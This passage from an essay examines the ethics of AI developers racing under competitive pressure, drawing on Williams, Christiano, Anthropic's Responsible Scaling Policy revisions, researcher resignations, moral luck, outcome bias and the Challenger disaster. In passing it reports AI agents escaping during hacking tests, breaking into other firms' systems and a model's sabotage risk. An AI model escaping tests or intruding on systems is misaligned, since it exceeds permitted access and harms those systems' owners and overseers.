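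### George and Jim

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, took the first approach in 1973 with two stories. George is a chemist with a family to support who can't find work. He strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons, but someone offers him a job developing them. If he refuses, a more eager chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Jim is a traveler who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot 20 villagers. The captain says that if Jim, as an honored guest, shoots one of the villagers, he will let the others go. If Jim declines, the soldiers will shoot all 20.

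A utilitarian easily concludes that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought George should refuse. He thought Jim probably should shoot, but that anyone who found this obvious had missed something. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains his objections that utilitarianism holds people responsible for too much, including what others do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. If he has to drop it whenever other people's behavior means that doing so would produce a better outcome, then other people are in effect deciding what he does with his life.

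Consequentialists reply that George is being self-indulgent, because his clear conscience won't help anyone the keener chemist's weapons kill. Glover had the same worry about people who keep their own hands clean. Williams later answered that refusing is self-indulgent if George wants to admire himself, but not if he is concerned about what the weapons do to people. This defends George's motives well, but it doesn't answer the objection about the victims. When the harm from refusing is as great and as certain as it is in Jim's case, most people side with the utilitarian, as Williams himself did with some reluctance.

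Williams's argument mainly supports refusing to do things, so it gives little support to a developer whose founders have devoted their lives to building AI. Rajczi (2009), in *Consequentialism, Integrity, and Ordinary Morality*, describes a common version, on which people need not always do the most good because morality must leave them room for their own projects. That permission is very different from permission to endanger other people for the sake of a project. A company also has no life of its own that a commitment could shape. The argument applies much better to a researcher whose employer asks her to help with something she thinks is reckless.

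### Keeping promises for the sake of results

The second approach accepts that only results matter. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose later work helped inspire Anthropic's safety framework, set it out in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He tries to choose the action with the best consequences, but when he imagines taking an action, he pretends that taking it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would.

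Suppose a company has promised six weeks of tests and is thinking of quietly stopping after two. An ordinary calculation includes the danger from an undetected fault and perhaps a small chance of being caught. Under Christiano's rule, the company must also count what it would have lost if everyone had known from the start that it would stop early in these circumstances. Regulators might have insisted on their own tests, and careful researchers might have worked elsewhere. This loss is usually large, because the company made the promise in order to be believed.

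Christiano argues that people base their expectations of someone on past dealings, reputation, experience of similar people, reasoning about what that person is likely to do, or attempts to read their character. Nearly all of these give real reasons to behave well, even though a secret decision can't change what people believed last year and so may seem to cause no loss. For example, a developer that breaks a pledge also makes people doubt other developers' pledges.

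A low chance of discovery also helps someone who breaks a promise less than one might expect. If people have a 50% chance of discovering the breach and would then withdraw $10 million of business, the expected loss is $5 million. If the chance is only 5%, they might withdraw $100 million, because they rarely get such evidence and because cheating when one is unlikely to be caught looks especially bad. The expected loss would still be $5 million. Christiano thinks something like this often happens, though he doesn't suggest that the stronger reaction always exactly offsets the lower chance of discovery.

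His rule has limits, some of which he points out himself. He doesn't treat promises as absolute, and would break one if the good of doing so outweighed even the harm of everyone having expected him to break it. Some of his reasons depend on a disputed theory of decision-making, in which people should choose partly as if they were settling what others who reason alike will do. Someone who counts only what an act causes would accept just some of his reasons. A developer that believes it is building the most important technology in history can also imagine a benefit big enough to outweigh almost any loss of trust.

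*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* adds that people trust someone who abhors lying more deeply than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation. They also trust an organization more if it avoids bad conduct because the conduct is wrong. If that is right, a company that keeps its word only because trust is useful will be trusted less than one that thinks breaking it is wrong.

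### Rules for people who may be wrong

Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally adopted them. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders recommends something close to this for AI companies. He worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and used to imagine what he would have done as a physicist working on the atomic bomb. He thinks a plausible argument from consequences would have supported continuing at each stage. He therefore wants principles that limit the damage when a person's picture of the world is wrong or the people around them have influenced their judgment.

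A careful company might do some good by following the rule "skip a precaution when you are sure that your rival is worse." But staff at several companies are sure that their rival is worse, and they can't all be right. If they all follow the rule, the industry skips many precautions, in some cases without the benefit that was supposed to justify skipping them.

Critics of rule consequentialism ask why anyone who cares about results should obey a rule when breaking it would clearly be better. A rule with an exception for every such case would simply permit whatever has the best results. The usual answer is that people are bad at recognizing the exceptions, especially when they stand to gain from one. This seems to apply to a company deciding whether to finish its own test.

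One of Saunders's principles is to impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times the costs are not enough, but that ten times the costs might be, if the company is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten. With 10,000 lives at stake, the invented drug shortcut that saved 770 lives broke even at an added risk of about 8%. A tenfold margin lowers the acceptable added risk to about 0.8%. This margin guards against bad estimates, but it sometimes rules out risks worth taking.

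The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made these questions urgent for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged to give away most of his fortune. A jury later convicted him of defrauding customers of billions of dollars. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote after the collapse that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist, wrote that fraud in the service of effective altruism was unacceptable, and that he would have said so beforehand, even about fraud that sent billions to good causes.

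A consequentialist could agree with both of them without accepting any new rule, because the fraud also had disastrous results. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* describes a standard defense that only a naive consequentialist looks at an act's first effects and ignores what it does to trust. But people excited about a plan are apt to be naive in this way. Following the rule "Don't spend customers' deposits" would have prevented the fraud without requiring anyone to forecast the effects on trust. "Run the monitors on every hacking test" is the same sort of rule. However, skipping a test is fraud only if the company leads people to believe that it ran the test.

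### What Anthropic promised

The best-known promise of this kind is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of someone using it to cause thousands of deaths. Anthropic planned to test for the next level whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and designed the tests to give an early warning. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, it would pause training or delay release until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

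Under the policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. In a footnote, it added that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The main exception was for an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe by building AI recklessly.

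Anthropic encouraged people to take the pledge seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The policy's second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But the same version made it easier to relax the rules, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the think tank GovAI. Under that version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

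| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing | What it allowed because of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training or delay release if the required safeguards weren't ready | Looser rules in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
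| February 2026 | To delay a highly capable model if it was clearly in the lead, or if all close rivals could show that their own were safe | No general duty to pause outside those cases |

Some of the early revisions were harmless. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, to improve their quality, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Rushing tests makes them worse, and it's hard to see how a three-day delay could have harmed anyone. Anthropic (2026) still publishes that admission in its log of changes, along with several others.

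In May 2025, the month Anthropic first put its ASL-3 safeguards into use, it also narrowed them, so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft barely affected the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. That may well be right, but a company that makes a commitment easier to meet just as it falls due should expect people to look closely at its reasons.

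### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. Most of the stricter safeguards for future models became industry recommendations that Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

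When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with several achievements. It had pushed the company to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the policy's danger thresholds had turned out to be vague. By 2025, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Slower studies didn't clearly show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such ambiguous evidence persuaded few people.

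Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected that the next thresholds might require security strong enough to stop governments from stealing models, which he thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. He believed that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also describes feeling enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached a threshold, because admitting that they had would have had such serious consequences, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

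The company replaced the pause with a roadmap of public safety goals and regular risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. Karnofsky compares the roadmap's goals to a runner's goal of setting a personal best. A runner with that goal will probably finish faster than one trying to break the world record, because the goal is within reach. He expects staff to work hard toward the roadmap's goals because missing them would embarrass the company.

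Embarrassment only works if people think worse of a company that falls short, yet Karnofsky also asks them not to presume that loosening a commitment is bad. He would answer that openly revising a poor goal is different from failing to reach a good one. But the company usually decides which of the two has happened, though Anthropic says it will try not to lower its goals merely because it can't meet them.

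Critics focused on the pledge that Anthropic had dropped. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the institute's co-director Sarah Myers West had understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building models it couldn't control. Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following the same path as OpenAI, and quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone." Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first. They worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

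They became more favorable after studying the details. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and paused, it would have lost its place at the frontier. If it had kept the pledge but used the exception for rivals, it would have been tempted to argue that each new danger was small. They preferred an open change to either option. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for safety work, and objected that the company would largely be evaluating itself.

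### Honest updating and breach

A man who has promised to drive a friend to the airport may cancel if his child falls ill, but not because the airport is far away, since he knew that when he promised. It also matters whether he calls the day before or an hour before the flight, and whether the friend has turned down another ride. Much the same questions help in judging a company that breaks a pledge, namely whether it could have foreseen the reason, how much notice it gave, and whether others had relied on the pledge.

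Anthropic gave little notice of the change, publishing the new version on the day it took effect, as its rules allowed. But it changed the policy before the pledge had forced it to pause, and Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal. A forced pause may not have been far off. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, a threshold in the old policy, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. It had also publicly addressed the risk of sabotage by the model in a report.

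The main reason for the change was foreseeable in 2023, when everyone knew that a company that paused might fall behind less careful ones. METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, discussed this danger at the time and suggested an exception for it, but Anthropic chose a much narrower one. Karnofsky also says that the lack of strong regulation was not a recent discovery. Other reasons were newer. Few people could have known in 2023 that a company would spend nine months and run a large trial without being able to tell whether its models were dangerous. The pressure on risk assessors was also easier to see from experience, and it is probably the best reason for the revision.

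Many people had relied on the pledge, or could have. Governments used such frameworks as a basis for laws, and 11 other companies wrote their own. Some of Anthropic's staff presumably joined partly because of the pledge. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." The policy did allow revisions, but if those include dropping the central promise for reasons known from the start, people were relying on little more than the company's intentions at the time.

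The revision was honest, but it broke a promise. Anthropic explained what it was doing and kept its existing safeguards, which is much better than leaving a pledge in place and ignoring it. Karnofsky may also be right that the new policy will reduce risk more than the old one. But Anthropic still had an obligation to the people who had trusted its promise. It could have partly met that obligation by announcing the change six months ahead, so that employees could decide whether to stay and legislators could decide whether to replace the pledge with a law.

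Christiano's rule leads to a similar conclusion. If everyone had known in 2023 that Anthropic would drop the pledge if rivals seemed unlikely to match it, the company would have gained less trust and probably fewer recruits from it. That loss counts against dropping the pledge, but dropping it might still be justified if a lone pause would make the world less safe, so the rule doesn't settle the matter by itself.

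Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. By the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it had gone a little further and said it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases its rules don't cover. That is welcome, but nobody can enforce a promise to consider pausing.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Promises of this kind depend on the people who test and train the models, and some of them have had to decide whether to continue. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, resigned in the same week as the Navier–Stokes proof. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left Anthropic after four months, two months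 before he would have received any shares. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he was sincere, although he still owned equity in OpenAI, which he also criticized.

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had understood, but felt they must race because someone less careful would otherwise win. The Free Press Journal reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not settle in its internal chat. He argued that anyone who wants to make AI safe on a compressed schedule should first be far more certain that no safer path exists. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

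He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, so his resignation is not evidence that the company had taken a particular shortcut. He predicted that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners." He thought exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China sometimes made it easier to justify pressing on. His prediction is reasonable given what other companies have done under competitive pressure, but the demand for more certainty is the stronger part of his case because it applies even to a company that has so far kept all its precautions.

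Hubinger answered the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc sees the two men as responding differently to the same trap, in which everyone thinks the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop it alone.

Their jobs may explain part of the difference. Coxon helped make models more capable, so he was in something like George's position, but with the added worry that his work sped up the race. Hubinger works on preventing the harm, and if he left, his replacement might be less able or less willing to speak openly about the danger. But his presence may also reassure people about a company that, by his own account, lacks a plan. The case for staying depends on whether his work and openness do enough good to outweigh the harm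 of that reassurance.

Neither man is quite in Jim's position. Jim knows that 20 people will die if he refuses and that 19 will live if he agrees. An AI researcher has to guess what rivals would do, but can also talk to them or campaign for a law. The more alternatives there are, the weaker the case for taking part in something one believes is wrong.

### Staying, objecting and leaving

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written extensively about the danger of AI systems seeking power, joined Anthropic in late 2025 and published his reasons. He wanted to help shape Claude's character and thought that doing so inside the company could do a lot of good. But he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that Anthropic was not immune to the pressures of the race. His decision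 shows that someone can join without believing the whole enterprise is justified, provided they think their own work makes it less dangerous.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has long treated the choice as dependent on the person and the job. It has generally favored work on safety, security and policy over work that mainly advances capabilities. That fits the difference between Hubinger's job and Coxon's, though the line between the two kinds of work isn't always clear. A safety technique can make a product easier to sell, and a researcher who learns how a model reasons may also learn how to improve it.

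Staff who stay can sometimes change what a company does, including by raising problems that outsiders wouldn't know about. When OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, Saunders noticed that the draft didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated as a Critical risk. A senior executive asked whether one couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models rated High or Critical unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and the company agreed.

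Saunders still thought the framework left too much to the chief executive, who could overrule the safety advisers. He proposed changes, felt that the leadership ignored him, and resigned. He had meant to go quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who stayed. Then he learned that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose vested shares, sometimes worth millions of dollars, if they criticized the company. OpenAI took steps to undo this only after the terms became public.

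Two of his principles apply to people in this position. One is to have an exit strategy when racing, which means writing down the conditions for stopping. The other is to notice when they can no longer uphold their principles, for instance because leadership withholds information or never seriously considers alternatives. In that case, he thinks the safest default is to leave.

Leaving also has drawbacks for everyone else. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up in the discussion about Critical models have now left OpenAI. If the most worried employees go first, the people who remain are less likely to object to the next draft. But leaving can draw attention that staying can't. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within a day or so, far more attention than a researcher with four months at the company could expect from an internal memo. Few resignations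 get nearly that much, and someone who leaves quietly may only make room for a more compliant successor.

Objecting from inside is therefore often the best first step for someone with real influence, but they need information and protection to do it. Anthropic now promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, and says it won't use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns. It also shares its full risk reports with employees, although in July 2026 it changed the audience from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some material was too sensitive to circulate more widely in a growing company. That may be true, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice when a report is wrong.

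Someone who stays also has to worry about her own judgment, because a good salary and likable colleagues make it easy to accept each new compromise. She could borrow Saunders's exit strategy and list, before the next big release, what would make her refuse to work on it. Her list might include an unmonitored test of a dangerous model, or a release that goes ahead against the safety team's advice. Giving the list to a friend outside the company would make it harder to change unnoticed.

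## Whether success afterwards vindicates the risk

A list of refusals written before a release records what its author thought before the outcome was known. If the release goes well, the list may look timid. The redemption claim, that a great enough result justifies the risk afterward, relies on that impression. Philosophers have disagreed for 50 years about how luck can affect a person's moral standing, and psychologists have measured how strongly it affects how people judge one another.

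### Moral luck

Many people believe that we should judge others only for what they can control. Yet they also blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian more than an equally drunk driver who gets home along an empty road, though neither controls whether a pedestrian steps out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as occurring when people are right to judge someone even though much of what they judge depended on things beyond that person's control.

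Bernard Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" for a 1976 symposium with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. His main example is a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang, 2018) explains that, in Williams's view, only success could give Gauguin a basis for thinking he had been right to go. Years of bad pictures would show that he had been wrong about himself, while a shipwreck on the way to Tahiti would leave the question open, because nobody would find out what he could have painted.

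Williams insists that Gauguin's family may go on complaining however good the paintings are. Success changes how Gauguin can look back on his life, because the paintings are now a large part of what that life means to him. They don't have that meaning for his wife and children, who lost a husband and father without agreeing to it. Similarly, a developer's staff may be glad they hurried if the gamble paid off. But if their agents broke into another firm's systems, that firm has no reason to withdraw its complaint just because the developer later proved a theorem.

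Williams also denied that the value of the art is what justifies Gauguin. He was attacking the idea that morality is both supreme and immune to luck, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, he thought we have to give up one of those two beliefs. He didn't claim that a good enough painting outweighs a broken family. Supporters of the redemption claim argue almost exactly that about theorems and drugs, so his argument doesn't help them much.

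Lang considers six readings of what could justify Gauguin and finds problems with all of them. On the most refined reading, success gives Gauguin a new outlook from which he no longer regrets his decision overall. Lang then imagines a painter who achieves very little, is disappointed, and later comes to feel that the attempt was what mattered. He also has a new outlook and no regrets, but it is hard to believe that this makes up for leaving his family. Similarly, a company that set out to cure diseases and ended up selling office software could sincerely come to think that the software had been worth the risk.

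Nagel was interested in blame. Besides the two drivers, he compares two assassins who shoot at someone, one of whom misses. Philosophers who reject moral luck think the members of each pair are equally to blame, and that we judge the killers more harshly only because their victims are dead. Their opponents think that being responsible for a death makes a person more blameworthy. Neither side thinks the lucky driver was right to drive home drunk. Even if moral luck exists, a reckless developer that harms nobody is still to blame, though less than one that causes a disaster.

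Only consequentialists who judge acts by their actual outcomes think that a lucky gamble was the right act. But nobody can use that standard to make a decision, because the outcome isn't known yet. When a company whose gamble paid off considers another shortcut, even these consequentialists have to base their advice on what is likely to happen.

Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we expect him to feel worse than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. A developer that took every reasonable precaution and still hurt someone through bad luck would be in the same position. It would have nothing to justify or excuse, but it should still treat the harm as its concern.

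### Good decisions and good outcomes

A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him from working. Without an operation, he can expect to live another 10 years. With it, he can expect 15 years free of pain, but 8% of patients die in surgery. If the 15 years apply to those who survive, the operation gives him an average of 0.92 × 15, or 13.8 years, so it is a reasonable choice. If 100 doctors each recommend it to such a patient, about eight of the patients will die in surgery, even though all 100 doctors gave the same good advice.

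A bad decision can look good just as easily. Suppose 100 companies each take a shortcut that will save 100 lives but has a 5% chance of killing 10,000 people. Together they will save 10,000 lives and kill about 50,000 people. But about 95 of the companies will do no harm, so anyone who looks only at those will see the lives saved and none of the deaths.

Outcomes are some evidence of how much risk a developer took when we can't see the odds. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be a careful one, whose releases each carry a 0.5% risk of disaster, or a careless one, whose releases carry 5%. One safe release raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to 51%, and ten in a row raise it to 61%. A single disaster raises the chance that it is careless to 91%. When disasters are rare, one is therefore much stronger evidence of bad judgment than a success is of good judgment, and a company can't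 fairly ask the public to weigh them equally.

### Outcome bias

The heart patient comes from an experiment in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). The psychologists asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and told them to judge the quality of the thinking. Some cases were identical except for the outcome. The decision to recommend the heart operation averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, decisions that turned out well scored 0.7 points higher. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, although outcomes had affected their own ratings.

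Baron and Hershey ran another experiment in case the students had thought the doctors knew something they didn't. In it, 40 people rated choices between cash gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the same gamble about 10 points higher when it paid off than when it lost. They also rated a choice about 5 points higher when the rejected option would have done badly. A careful developer could therefore look as if it wasted its time by waiting if a rival releases an untested model and nothing happens.

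The original samples were tiny, but the result has been replicated. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version of the heart case. The effects were between 0.77 and 1.1 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Effects of this size mean that a random participant who read about a success would think better of the decision than one who read about a failure roughly 71% to 78% of the time. Even people who said outcomes shouldn't count showed an effect of 0.64.

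The participants were students and online workers who had nothing at stake and were judging strangers. Directors, regulators and journalists have more information and more time, but they usually know how a release turned out before they judge it, and there is no obvious reason to think the outcome doesn't sway them too. A company's own staff may well be worse judges, since they also want the decision to have been right. One easy remedy is for the company to write down its estimate of the risk before a release and have someone grade the decision before the results come in.

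### Near misses

When a decision goes badly wrong and only luck prevents the damage, a rational observer should often be more worried than before. Suppose a company thinks that 1 in 1,000 of its hacking tests will let an agent escape and that 1 in 10 escapes will do serious harm, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per test. Then agents escape in 3 of its next 100 tests and do no harm. The company might reasonably lower its estimate that an escape will be harmful to 1 in 13. But escapes are evidently about 30 times as common as it thought, so the total risk per test is about 23 times its first estimate.

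People tend to think that success vindicates the risk. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organizations seldom learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and so feel safer. In one study, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission had failed.

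Dillon and Tinsley also had people decide whether to drive an imaginary Mars rover through a dangerous storm. Everyone received the same failure data, but only half learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of those who knew this drove on, compared with 13% of the others, as the two researchers and a colleague later wrote in the *Harvard Business Review*. The near misses seemed to change how dangerous the storm felt more than people's estimates of the probability of failure.

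Surviving a risk can justify some confidence about facing it again. A rover that has come through 50 storms is probably sturdier than its designers feared. Surviving three or four is much weaker evidence, especially if the rover nearly broke down. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who thought of a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterward, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm.

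These participants all decided individually, though some worked for an organization that launches spacecraft. A company has logs, review meetings and security staff that might correct one person's false sense of safety. But it can also base policy on that feeling, as Google arguably did when it kept its model's break-ins quiet because it thought its safeguards had worked.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

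The best-known account of an organization that became used to danger concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had burned through. A presidential commission reported that managers had ignored their engineers to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch as an example of misconduct, but after years of work in an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that it was a mistake. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how she reached that view and developed the concept of the normalization of deviance to explain the accident.

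#### How the damage became normal

After some early shuttle flights, engineers who examined the boosters found that hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which the design did not allow for. They treated this as a sign of possible danger, calculated how much erosion the joint could tolerate, and classed the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again and came back safely. The tolerance they had calculated became an engineering standard, and the safe flight became a precedent for accepting the next case of damage. This sequence repeated flight after flight, and NASA gradually accepted more erosion.

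The warnings were easy to misread. When several undamaged flights followed a damaged one, engineers concluded that their latest repair had worked. They attributed some of the damage to rare conditions. Once erosion became frequent, they took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as expected.

In 1985, after one mission came back with extensive damage to a booster joint, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. Under NASA's rules, this required an extra review before each launch, after which a manager could sign a waiver, although the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster assumed it should have grounded the shuttle. The manager of the booster project waived the constraint before every flight from then until the disaster, and nobody fixed the joint.

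The forecast for the Challenger launch was unusually cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. They didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, then overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

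#### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan explains this partly by the sequence itself, which led everyone involved to regard the damage as tolerable. She adds that NASA depended on Congress for money and had to show that the shuttle could fly often and cheaply. NASA halted flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. The booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive to lose, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings."

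She also blames the way information reached senior officials. Engineers spent whole days arguing over thick packets of charts, but by the final review their arguments took up only two pages and ten minutes. Senior officials knew about the erosion but not how uncertain the case for tolerating it was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because it happened without anyone having to hide anything.

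The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot makes people think the next is safer. Vaughan replies that NASA relied on engineering analysis as well as on past luck. She is probably right about how the engineers saw their decisions, but Feynman was right that the safe flights proved little. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

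#### Objections to Vaughan's account

The main criticism of Vaughan is that she lets individuals off too lightly. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, objected to her conclusions. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." In a review essay, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, the philosopher Robert Allinson attacks the idea that such disasters arise from the banality of life in an organization. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, by Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, treats the unclear relation between individual and organizational responsibility as the central ethical problem of the case.

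One can also object that following the rules doesn't rule out misconduct. Vaughan shows that the managers completed the required reviews and waivers, but people sometimes follow a procedure to protect themselves from blame for a decision they know is dubious. Her evidence is also weaker for Thiokol than for NASA, and it was Thiokol's managers who set aside their engineers' advice.

This criticism seems right about the night before the launch but less convincing about the years before that. Until that night, the engineers had agreed with the managers that the boosters were an acceptable risk, and had written the analyses that supported this. Boisjoly himself had agreed. But that night several engineers saw the danger and explained it, so NASA's culture had not made it invisible, and the managers could have listened. *Explaining Disasters* sensibly points out that people naturally look for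 a single type of explanation, when the launch involved both bad engineering and bad management.

Vaughan points out that the commission called seven engineers who had opposed the launch to testify, but none of the engineers on the same teleconference who had favored it. Because its members knew about the explosion, they looked for flawed decisions and for people who had warned against them. An investigator who reads an AI developer's messages after a disaster will surely find warnings too, but needs to know how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster.

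#### Columbia, and what carries over

NASA repeated the pattern. Pieces of foam insulation had been hitting shuttles for years before one fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that NASA had replaced the managers and changed many procedures after Challenger. But the programs still funded the people who checked their safety, and Congress and the White House still set budgets that rewarded frequent flights. A developer that responds to an incident by adding a monitor, without changing its release schedule or its reviewers' independence, may be making the same mistake.

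Unlike the laboratory experiments, Challenger is evidence about an organization, but it is one case, and AI companies differ from NASA. The shuttle flew a few times a year, and engineers could examine its boosters afterward. A developer can run thousands of tests in a week and record each one, so it has a much better chance of spotting a trend if anyone looks. But it also has less time to react. O-ring erosion went on for years, while OpenAI had only weeks between its first warnings and the Hugging Face breach. The staff who saw those warnings didn't all understand what the others had seen, which resembles structural secrecy more than a slow change in standards.

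### Good deeds and later carelessness

Success may also make a company feel entitled to be less careful. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for cases where a good deed makes people more willing to do something questionable afterward. In the experiments that made the idea well known, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave students a chance to show they were not prejudiced, for instance by rejecting crudely sexist statements or by choosing an outstanding woman or Black man for an imaginary job. Students who had done so were then more willing to say that a different job would better suit a man or a white person.

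Many similar experiments followed. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and estimated the average effect at a Cohen's d of 0.31. With an effect of that size, about 59% of the time a person who has just done a good deed would behave worse than someone who hasn't. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, as one would expect if researchers and journals had left out experiments that found no effect.

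All three researchers also worked with a colleague to repeat a well-known 2009 study, which had found that people gave less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. In *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues report that they tested 105 students, then 150, then 940 people online, and did not find the effect in any of the three attempts.

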